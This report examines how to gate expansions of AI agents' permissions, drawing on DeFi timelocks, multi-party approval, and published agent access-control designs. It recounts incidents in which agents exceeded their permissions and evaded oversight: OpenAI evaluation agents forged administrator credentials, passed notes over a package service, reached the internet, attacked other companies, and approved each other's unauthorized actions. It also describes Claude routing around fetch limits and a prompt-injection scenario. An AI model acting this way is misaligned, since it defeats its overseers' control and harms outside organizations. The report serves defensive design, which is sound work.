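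OpenAI initially gave the agents a shared login to an internal service for downloading software packages. In May, some agents used it to leave notes for one another, which OpenAI says required no security flaw. In late June, agents found a flaw that gave the shared login administrator rights, and one created a lasting account. After the July attacks, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

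Creating an administrator account expands permissions, so a required delay or approval could in principle have held it up. But the agents controlled the service that created the accounts and could probably have switched off any check inside it. A check outside the service would not have helped much either, because by mid-July the agents had the key that the service used to sign administrators' credentials and could forge new ones. On a blockchain, someone who steals an administrator's key still has to wait out a timelock, because every computer on the network enforces it. In a company, whoever controls the permission server can remove any delay that the server enforces.

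A team at OpenAI saw some of the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, almost eight weeks after the first sighting, which is longer than any practical delay would have lasted.

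On July 5, OpenAI took the package service offline after the agents' heavy use crashed it. It then withdrew the shared login from new work and blocked the known flaws. On July 7 it restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, the decision that most resembled a permission expansion. By July 8 agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet.

Restarting the evaluations meant giving agents back some of their access, a decision suited to multi-party approval. A second approver might still have agreed to the restart, because the leaders in charge of the response didn't know how significant the message board was. Under later, more cautious rules for restarts, OpenAI clears the affected models separately for each use, with a review and limits on network access.

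An outside review by METR and Redwood Research (2026), two organizations that study risks from AI, focused on the week before July 13 and left out the attack on OpenAI's own computers. The details of July 19 therefore come from OpenAI, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings.

#### Anthropic's tests and internal use

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the real internet.

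Nobody decided to grant that access, so an approval step would have had no request to examine. To catch the mistake, a team would have had to test what the agents could reach and compare that with what people had approved. Such a mistake can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of agents' work and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only after discovering in August that the search had missed some records.

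Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

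These cases didn't depend on anyone expanding Claude's permissions either. Claude could submit the form because it already had access to the website. The limits on the fetching tool didn't cover links that redirect elsewhere. Stricter approval for changing those limits would have made no difference, because Claude got around them without changing them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that doesn't depend on a permission request. It checks for agents that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it, or unexpectedly reach the internet. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a pause guardian in decentralized finance, the classifier can stop an agent but can't give it new permissions, so a false alarm only interrupts a test run.

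#### Binance's AI tool

In the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance, attackers used one of the company's own AI tools to move between employees' accounts. If the tool already had permission to act in those accounts, the attackers only needed to control it. In that case, a delay or multi-party approval could have helped only earlier, when somebody decided how many accounts the tool should be able to reach.

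### Who may ask for approval

Microsoft engineers built the production system mentioned earlier, in which agents cannot open requests for multi-party approval, the most sensitive kind. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* covers eight months of the system's use at a cloud provider, where more than 20 agents help run a network across hundreds of data centers.

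The rules become stricter as the possible damage grows. By default, agents can only read. Changing a configuration requires extra rights that last at most eight hours, and an agent can do so only through a playbook, a fixed series of steps that people have already reviewed. For writes to production, a person must make the request and several parties must approve each operation.

The engineers argue that agents should never be able to authorize their own high-risk operations. This doesn't fully explain why a person must start the approval process, because asking for approval is different from giving it. But an agent that can open requests can also choose when to ask, describe the change in its own words and try again after a refusal, and repeated requests wear reviewers down. The rule also ensures that at least one person wants the change before the approvers see it.

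Agents can also approve one another's actions informally. During the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent recognized that it was about to run unauthorized code on another company's system and paused. A second agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent was part of the same attack, so its approval was not an independent check.

In other systems, an agent's attempt to take a restricted action triggers the approval request. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Both systems hold the action until a person approves or rejects it. One person's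 approval is enough in PegasusAI Studio and in the Kubernetes paper's worked example, so neither provides the protection of a multisig.

The Kubernetes design also treats repeated refusals as a warning, stopping the agent and handing the problem to a person. That would suit an agent that looks for ways around restrictions, as Claude did in most of Anthropic's cases.

### Keeping an agent away from its own settings

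An agent that can edit its own settings can expand its permissions without asking anyone. PegasusAI Studio addresses this by limiting where agents can write without approval. They may freely edit the folders that hold the user's projects and data, but writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires approval. This covers changes to the agent's configuration and to the files that set up the user's command line.

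Thareja and colleagues added this rule after trying out the service. They also made agents ask before submitting any computation to the shared machines, so a tired user can turn off confirmation for routine commands and still get this prompt.

The location rule is easy to understand, but it relies on the permission checks built into each coding agent. Agents run under the user's account, so the operating system would let them change their own settings. If a check fails to detect that a command will write to the settings file, the agent could make the change without asking the user for approval.

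Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and puts the checks outside it. A gateway examines every request the agent makes. The cluster then checks again and rejects any attempt by an agent to change programs in the area where agents run. Agents' roles don't let them edit access rules. The team that runs the platform controls the link between an agent and its cloud account, so the agent can't give itself wider cloud access by editing its own labels. An attacker would therefore need to defeat more than one check. But OpenAI's agents got through several layers, so the number of checks matters less than whether one flaw can defeat them all at once.

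### How long an approval lasts

In the Kubernetes design, the approver sees who made the request, the reason for it, the exact command and a preview of what it will change. As in ZeroGate, each approval covers one exact action, and the gateway checks that action against a hash of the tool and the command's details.

The approval also expires, unlike the signatures that Drift's thieves stored. Even an approval for an exact command can become outdated, because the hash doesn't cover the system's state. Restarting a service might be harmless at noon but cause an outage during the evening peak, so approvals for actions whose effects depend on timing should expire quickly.

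The same design records a hash of each tool's description when people approve the tool, and blocks the tool if the description changes. This protects agents if a tool's owner later adds misleading instructions to the description. But an outside company could change what its tool does without changing the description, much as Tornado Cash's attacker changed the program at an approved address. For tools that the organization runs itself, the design also locks the exact version of the program.

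Microsoft's grants expire after eight hours, which limits how long a mistaken one can last, but the holder can use it more than once in that time. The multi-party approvals for production each cover only one operation, so a second mistake needs a second set of approvals.

### How quickly the rules can change

In Microsoft's system, each team writes the access rules for the tools it owns. A change to the rules needs a reviewer's approval and takes effect less than 30 seconds after the team accepts it. A single production write can therefore be subject to a stricter check than a lasting change to what an agent may do. Platform-wide limits that the teams can't override reduce the danger, but if a reviewer makes a mistake within those limits, colleagues have almost no time to object.

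The Microsoft engineers also measured how long rule changes took. When one central team handled all the rules, the median change took 5.3 days. After tool owners took over, it took 0.8 days, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Adding a 24-hour delay to every change would allow time to respond and still keep the median to 1.8 days, about a third of the original figure. The comparison covers only a few months before and after the handover, so other improvements may have contributed.

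Only expansions of an agent's permissions should have to wait, so that a team can still remove a compromised agent's rights at once. For this purpose, the Kubernetes design includes a practiced shutdown procedure that withdraws the agent's credentials, cuts its network access and closes its gateway sessions.

### What has been measured

| System | Status | Who approves | What the developers measured |
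|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's network system | In production for eight months | Several parties for production writes, a reviewer for changes to the rules | No unauthorized writes, 47 blocked attempts to gain extra rights, 0.3% of legitimate operations refused |
| PegasusAI Studio | In use on a public research cloud | The user | Whether the system worked in case studies |
| The Kubernetes design | A published design | A person, such as the engineer on call | No attack or performance results |

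Microsoft's figures are the strongest of these, but they are weaker evidence for multi-party approval than they seem. Agents could neither write to production directly nor ask for approval to do so, so the ban on writing may have prevented the harm by itself. The count of unauthorized writes would also leave out any harmful change that the rules allowed.

Some of the 47 attempts were probably mistakes. The engineers found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated abilities. Blocking those attempts is useful, but it doesn't show how well the gate would resist a determined attacker. The low rate of wrongful refusals suggests that strict automatic rules need not interrupt much routine work.

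The PegasusAI Studio case studies show that work can proceed with approvals in place. In one, an agent was repairing a computation that reconstructs images of a black hole. Two runs failed because required software was missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the software and ran the computation again. All 55 jobs succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. The study didn't test whether users would refuse a harmful request.

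Thareja and colleagues want evidence before they let agents do more without approval. Their service records whether a user sought an agent's help after a failure, whether the next run succeeded, and whether the user thought the advice had fixed the problem. They would use these records to decide, for example, whether agents can resubmit a repaired computation on their own. They had not yet collected users' opinions of the advice, and still required approval for every submission.

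### Production access and model weights

Approval rules at cloud providers and AI laboratories can protect production systems, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or agents' permissions. Microsoft's multi-party rule controls production access one operation at a time, while a separate review covers agents' lasting permissions. GitHub's deployment reviewers also control access to production.

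Anthropic introduced a new security standard, ASL-3, when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Claude 4 You*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes the company's explanation that the standard makes model weights harder to steal. After its July incident, OpenAI moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

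Protecting a model's weights limits who can copy or run it, but not what a running agent may do with its tools. A laboratory could require two people to approve any access to the weights and still let one engineer connect an agent to production. Permission gates without weight protection leave an equally serious gap, because someone who can copy the weights can run the model on another computer, where none of the laboratory's gates apply.

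### When a company copies or replaces an agent

A company can expand its agents' powers without editing a permission, by running a second copy of an agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units of money and run one process in production. The agent creates two improved versions of itself. A reviewer finds each version safe and gives it the same rights as the original. Together the two versions can now spend 200 units and run two processes, although nobody approved either increase.

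Zhu and Wang propose a ledger, outside the agents' control, that jointly tracks the rights of all versions of an agent. If the original agent has used 30 of its 100 units, two successors must share the remaining 70. The ledger also handles several changes that might look like routine maintenance.

| Change | What can go wrong | The ledger's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an agent | The old and new versions both keep working after a crash | Retire one and activate the other in a single step |
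| Returning to an earlier version | The old version recovers money it has already spent or rights it has lost | Treat it as a new version and restore nothing |
| Withdrawing an agent's rights | A descendant that was offline returns and uses them | Cancel the rights of every descendant that depends on them |
| Dividing rights between copies | One can read secrets and the other can send messages, so together they can leak the secrets | Check the complete action against one grant |
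| Approving a new version | The agent controls all the supposedly separate approvers | Count approvers by who controls them |

The last rule addresses the problem seen at Ronin, where one company controlled five of the nine approvals. If a company lets AI agents approve permission changes, copying an approving agent could add votes without adding independent judgment. Changing the approval threshold would normally require a formal decision, but starting another copy of an agent might not.

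Ordinary model updates can raise the same problem. In Microsoft's system, part of an agent's authority comes from the identity of the service that runs it. If the company switches that service to a new model, the model would presumably inherit that authority without any change to the access rules. A more capable model might then use it in ways the original reviewers never considered. Zhu and Wang's ledger instead includes the code and security-relevant settings in each version's identity, so a replacement needs a new decision.

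Zhu and Wang tested two separate implementations of a prototype on the same 32 decisions. All 64 answers were as expected, including 36 refusals, and the prototype also passed tests with simulated crashes and competing requests. It made the same decisions when they connected it to two existing self-modifying systems. But they selected the cases themselves, and the prototype doesn't verify who sends a request.

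The ledger also works only if every important action passes through it. At OpenAI on July 19, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to create new administrator credentials. Withdrawing the earlier agents' rights would not have stopped this, because the package service accepted anything signed with the key. OpenAI would also have had to replace the key.

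## How permission changes for AI agents could be gated

Nearly all the evidence on delaying permission changes comes from decentralized finance, so a company relying on it has to check how an AI agent differs from a smart contract.

### Limits of the comparison

A queue on a blockchain is public. An outside adviser, delegates and rival token holders had all read Compound's Proposal 289 before it could take effect. When a company queues a change to its agent's permissions, only its own staff can see it, and they probably won't look unless that is somebody's job. Unlike Compound's depositors, the company's customers can't leave during the wait, because they don't know a change is pending and the company already holds their data.

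An agent can also take part in the decision about its own permissions. It may draft the request, choose the reasons given for it and write the code that approvers inspect, whereas a smart contract plays no part in the vote on its own upgrade. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access, and a review of the agent's own access can miss this.

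Agents also act quickly. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) contrasts agents that propose actions at "machine time" with approvals and audits that run at "human time". An agent's speed matters little while a permission waits in the queue, because the agent can't use it yet. Once the permission takes effect, an agent can do far more damage than a person could in the hour before anyone notices.

Unlike Drift, which couldn't recover the money that thieves had moved, a company can withdraw a permission as soon as someone objects to it. The withdrawal may take a while to work, though. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) note in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that software may have stored the old credential and that requests already under way will finish. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026)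 give the example of a purchasing agent whose owner corrects its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

Withdrawing a permission also doesn't undo what the agent has done with it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) treats reads as trivially reversible, writes as recoverable with extra work if another action can compensate for them, and disclosures, physical actions and spending as irreversible. A company can replace a bad release in minutes, but if that release sent customer records to a stranger, the company is no better off than Drift, because it can't recall them.

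### Three approaches

#### Joint approval and a delay for every major expansion

Major expansions of an agent's permissions are rare enough to justify this much care. If a team makes one a month, an hour of review and a day's wait slow its work very little.

The delay protects against the approvers' mistakes. At Drift, Radiant and Bybit, it would have given colleagues a day to stop the changes that signers had been tricked into approving.

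Human approvers are also less likely than a second AI agent to share the first agent's blind spots. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) expresses joint approval as a rule that software can apply. Riskier changes need more approvals, a more varied set of evaluators, or human review, and some evaluators may have a veto.

#### Automated rules and short-lived permissions

Supporters of automation reply that a company needn't grant lasting permissions at all. Employers gave people broad roles because nobody could work out the exact permissions an employee needed for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can compute the permissions each task needs when assigning it. The agent then receives no other credentials that it could misuse, however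 capable it is.

Software can also decide fast enough to keep up with agents. On one workstation, Fatmi's prototype took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to decide on an action, and 95% of decisions took less than 10 milliseconds.

*CreepScope* (2026) estimates how much unnecessary access short-lived permissions could remove. It replays 12 workflows and counts, at every step, the permissions that an agent could still use but no longer needed. The average total was 26 when the agent received every permission at the start, 13 when it received permissions as needed but kept them, and zero when each permission ended with the step that required it. The zero follows from the set-up, because the permissions each step needed were known in advance, whereas real software would have to predict them.

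Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent hold very few rights and borrow others for a limited time, within boundaries its owner has set, with each loan using up part of a budget. In their example, an agent encounters a hidden instruction to collect and publish its user's private code. It borrows access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks the ninth. When it tries to publish, the software blocks it because the session has already combined outside text with private code. The owner receives one prompt about 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. The example uses invented settings, and whether real agents would request permissions sparingly remains an open question.

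#### Grading changes by reversibility and possible harm

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. Permissions for high-stakes work would last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require approval from a person or a third party.

The main argument for grading is that reviewers' attention is scarce. If requests to read test logs go in the same queue as requests to delete a database, reviewers will have less time for the database requests. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the number of reviews per person. When requests exceed that limit, they recommend slowing the process, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

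*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort individual actions. Software blocks anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. Sorting errors either hold up safe work or let dangerous actions through, and finer categories take more work to maintain. Attackers will also try to get a dangerous change into a lenient category, perhaps one that sounds as routine as the asset listing at Drift.

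### What the disagreement turns on

How well joint approval works depends largely on whether reviewers notice bad requests. Anthropic's testers seldom did, but the volunteers who saw the clearest display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment usually did. Supporters of joint approval assume that people would review a rare, well-explained expansion of permissions at least as well as those volunteers reviewed single actions, which is plausible but untested.

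The case for short-lived permissions depends on how quickly harm follows a bad grant. Limiting a permission to 20 minutes does not stop a leak that takes five seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they come close to grading permissions when they say that the owner should forbid a right, or require approval for each use, if nobody could undo its misuse.

Someone must also write the rules that the software applies. Expanding those rules is itself a permission change, and a more powerful one than any temporary permission the software grants. The rules are also hard to write well. Yan concludes from the experiment in which people mostly chose "ask" that rules set in advance help only if they settle real decisions.

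The three approaches therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Short-lived permissions suit the everyday use of a right, while joint approval and a delay suit changes to the limits within which software may grant that right. Grading each change determines which process applies. The remaining dispute is about intermediate cases, such as permission to deploy a little-used internal tool, where there is too little evidence to say which process should apply.

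### Delays on agents' market transactions

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues proposed a different use of delay, "mandatory transaction delays" in marketplaces where agents from many organizations trade under shared rules. After an agent decided to buy or to switch suppliers, there would be a wait before the transaction went through.

A delay is meant to slow down feedback loops. Suppose one energy company cuts its price slightly and thousands of shopping agents switch to it at once. The company raises its price in response, and all the agents leave for the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. A delay would give suppliers, regulators and other agents more time to respond.

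The risk that copies of one agent could all make the same mistake is credible, but there is little evidence that a delay would reduce it. Reid and colleagues cite *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), which warns of this risk. It points to the 2010 Flash Crash, when about $1 trillion of share value disappeared in 15 minutes, and leaves open how to intervene. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reproduces two of three historical patterns of market failure in a simulation whose agents make decisions as real language models do.

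A uniform delay might not help. If every agent waits ten minutes, they all still switch at the same time, but using prices that are ten minutes old, which can make swings larger. Giving each agent a different, random delay would do more to spread out the switches. Agents may also learn to race for speed or hold back strategically, depending on what the market's rules reward, as *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) warns.

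A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when it detects trouble, and does not delay trading otherwise. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes one that starts by limiting particular fast-moving agents and can go as far as pausing all nonessential activity. But a breaker acts only after the damage has begun. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a fleet of purchasing agents with a breaker that stopped them when losses reached a set limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times when it detected them 50 time steps late.

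These delays would slow every transaction, whereas a delay on permission changes affects only a few decisions a month, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. Reid and colleagues separately propose "clearance periods," which are closer to a timelock. After two agents agree on a deal, their owners would have some time to cancel it before it becomes final.

### A design for deployment rights

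For example, the coding agent that fixes bugs needs someone to approve each deployment. Its team wants to let it deploy one service, which handles customers' invoices, without approval. The agent could deploy only code that has passed its tests and that a person has accepted into the main version. The following rules would control this expansion of its permissions.

| Rule | Setting in this example | Evidence behind it | What rests on judgment |
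|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions take effect at once | Any on-call engineer, or the monitoring software, can remove a right | Compound's pause guardian; the team that needed a flaw in its own timelock to remove access quickly | Who may do it |
| Expansions wait | 24 hours after the last approval, not counting weekends and holidays | Drift, whose team reacted to the theft in under three hours | The length |
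| Approvers are independent | One from operations and one from security, neither on the agent's team | Ronin, where one company controlled five approvals; studies of second checkers | Two approvers rather than three |
| Approvers see the exact change | The enforcing software lists the old rights, the new ones and what they make reachable | Hossain and colleagues' experiment; Radiant; Tornado Cash | The layout |
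| Approvals expire | An unused approval lapses after two working days, and the permission after 90 days | The signatures that Drift's thieves stored | Both periods |
| A separate canceller watches the queue | Someone outside both groups is on duty, and the clock stops if nobody is | Compound's gaps without a canceller; six unnoticed days at Ronin | How to staff it |
| Emergency power cannot expand rights | One on-call engineer can pause the agent or reduce its rights | Drift's council, which could do far more; Balancer's pools | Whether one person is enough |
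| Changes to these rules wait longest | Seven days and three approvers | Timelocks that govern themselves; Drift's replacement council | The length and the third approver |

The evidence supports the kind of rule more strongly than it supports any number in the table. Once the company has measured how long its canceller takes to respond, it can use the earlier formula to replace the 24 hours with its own figure.

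#### Choosing the approvers

Operations and security each have three people who can approve, and a change needs one approval from each team. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any one person, and anyone on each list may approve, the attacker gets both approvals 2.0% of the time. If the software instead picks one person from each list at random, the figure falls to 0.25%. A resubmitted request has to go back to the same two people, or the attacker could keep trying until the software picked two people the attacker had compromised. Legitimate requests may take longer to get an answer, but they are delayed by a day anyway.

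Neither approver sees the other's decision before making their own. An AI reviewer may block a request but not approve one, so it can catch what the approvers miss when they are tired without replacing either of them.

#### Showing what the permission reaches

The agent can't open customers' invoices, but the service it deploys can. If a harmful change gets past the tests and the person who accepted the code, deploying it could expose every invoice. The approvers' screen therefore has to list everything the service can reach as well as the agent's rights. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building such explanations from facts held by the software that issues permissions, because a hidden instruction may control what the agent writes. The agent can supply a description, but the screen should show it separately.

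#### Making reductions work at once

Once the expansion takes effect, the agent gets a credential for each deployment that expires after 20 minutes. The software also checks at the moment of deployment that the agent is still allowed to deploy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) shows why this second check matters. In its example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 of its authority. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit shrinks and the version becomes 42. A check at execution rejects the order, whereas software that relied on the earlier approval would send it.

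A reduction in an agent's permissions also has to reach any agents that agent has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass to them automatically, and that each have a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive.

#### What counts as a rule change

The seven-day delay applies to changing the approvers, the canceller or the delays themselves. It also applies to replacing the agent's model, running another copy of the agent or moving it to a different account, since each can expand what the agent can do without anyone editing a permission. This can delay an urgent model update, unless the company is willing to run the new model with fewer rights in the meantime.

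### Three requests

#### A routine request

On Tuesday at 10:00 a developer files the request to let the agent deploy the invoice service. The operations reviewer approves it at 13:30 and the security reviewer at 15:00. The second approval starts the 24-hour delay and alerts the canceller, who has read the request by 16:20 and sees no problem. The permission takes effect on Wednesday at 15:00, 29 hours after the request. Until then the developer keeps approving deployments one at a time.

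The request takes an hour of work if each of the three reviewers spends 20 minutes on it. Renewals add to that. A company with 50 such agents and a 90-day limit would spend about 200 hours a year reviewing renewals. With a 30-day limit it would spend about 600 hours, and reviewers would see two or three nearly identical requests every working day. They would probably soon stop reading carefully.

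#### A deceptive request

The agent reads an outside library's documentation, which contains a hidden instruction. It then drafts a request for a "read-only log viewer". The tool does show logs, but it also has a command that changes which release customers receive. A hurried developer files the request on Friday at 16:30. Both reviewers skim it, miss the extra command shown on their screens, and approve the request by 17:20.

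The clock stops for the weekend, so the permission would take effect on Monday at 17:20. The canceller opens the request on Monday at 9:30, asks the developer why a log viewer needs to change releases, and cancels it at 10:15, with about seven hours to spare. If the clock had kept running, the agent would have received the permission on Saturday at 17:20, almost 41 hours before the canceller acted.

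The design depends heavily on how well people read the requests. If the two reviewers and the canceller make independent mistakes and each misses 24% of bad requests, as volunteers did with the clearest display, about 1.4% would get past all three. If each misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, 64% would get through. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company measure its own reviewers' miss rate by slipping known bad requests into the queue and counting how many they catch. This would also provide some of the missing evidence on rare expansions.

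#### An urgent security fix

On Saturday at 2:00, the company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its login service. The agent writes a fix by 2:10 but doesn't have permission to deploy that service. If it had to wait for its permissions to be expanded, the waiting period would not start until Monday, and the agent could not deploy the fix until midnight on Monday night, about 70 hours later.

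Nobody needs to expand the agent's permissions, however. At 2:15 the on-call engineer turns off the login option that contains the flaw. She reviews the agent's fix, a colleague approves this one deployment, and she deploys the fix herself at 3:00. The agent has saved her the work of writing it, and its permissions haven't changed since midnight.

This works only while people can still deploy without the agent. It also scales badly. If 200 services contained the flaw and each took an engineer ten minutes, four engineers would need more than eight hours. The company could approve an emergency right in advance that covers only updates to a named library and that two people could switch on for an hour. That would be faster, but it would be a standing approval that an attacker could look for, like the fast route at Beanstalk. The risk may be worth taking for a company with several hundred services,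 but probably not for one with a handful.

### What the gate would miss

A permission can look harmless to everyone who reads the request and still lead to harm weeks later. The 90-day limit doesn't prevent that, so the company still needs software that monitors what the agent deploys and can stop it.

The gate also can't review access that nobody requests. Parkinson and colleagues warn that tools may hold their own credentials, so an agent can sometimes do more than its official list of rights allows. And if agents take over the server that grants permissions, as they did at OpenAI, they can ignore every rule in the table. The company should therefore keep the gate's signing keys on a system that the agent can't reach, and regularly test what the agent can actually do.

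### Many small expansions

Suppose a team asks each month for its agent to be allowed to deploy one more service, and reviewers approve each request because it looks much like the last. After a year the agent can deploy a dozen more services, although nobody has decided that one agent should control so much. An attacker could also deliberately split a large expansion of permissions into small requests. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a similar problem with actions, in which individually allowed steps add up to a change in the business that nobody authorized.

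In Mohammadi's simulation, fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company's limit on total exposure was $250,000. A price alert then made buying attractive to all of them at once. Every order passed its own check, but total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the limit.

In the simulation, a shared ledger largely removed the advantage of splitting orders. It added up the loss that would probably remain from each order after any refund or recovery, and refused orders once the total reached the limit. When an attacker broke a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the separate checks allowed all of it, while the ledger allowed $459,000.

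A company could keep a similar account of its agents' permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. If deploying a service counts as writing and each agent has a limit of 12 points, permission to deploy a fifth service would exceed the limit. The request would then count as a rule change, with a seven-day wait and three approvers, who would see all the agent's rights instead of only the latest addition. Copies of the agent would have to share its 12-point limit. Reviewers should also see the full list at renewal, when they can most easily remove rights the agent no longer uses.

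Points alone would miss dangerous combinations, so Parkinson and colleagues forbid any session from having all three of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things outside. In the invoice example, applying this rule strictly would stop the agent that deploys the service from also reading outside documentation, because the service holds customers' data and deploying it changes what customers use. The company would need one agent to read documentation and write code, a person to accept the code, and a separate agent to deploy it.

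Limits on the total also delay legitimate work. In Mohammadi's simulation, the ledger allowed only 14% of the orders during the rush, and ordinary orders afterwards had to wait until the budget reset. The ledger also depends on accurate charges. When the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Charges for permissions would be even harder to set, because nobody knows in advance what an agent will do with a permission.

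Adding up risks is also unreliable when agents fail together. Mohammadi examined records of agents that had met the same planted instruction while working on different tasks, and found that on average 84% took the same external action. A company that limits each agent separately, assuming only one will fail at a time, could therefore lose far more than it planned for.
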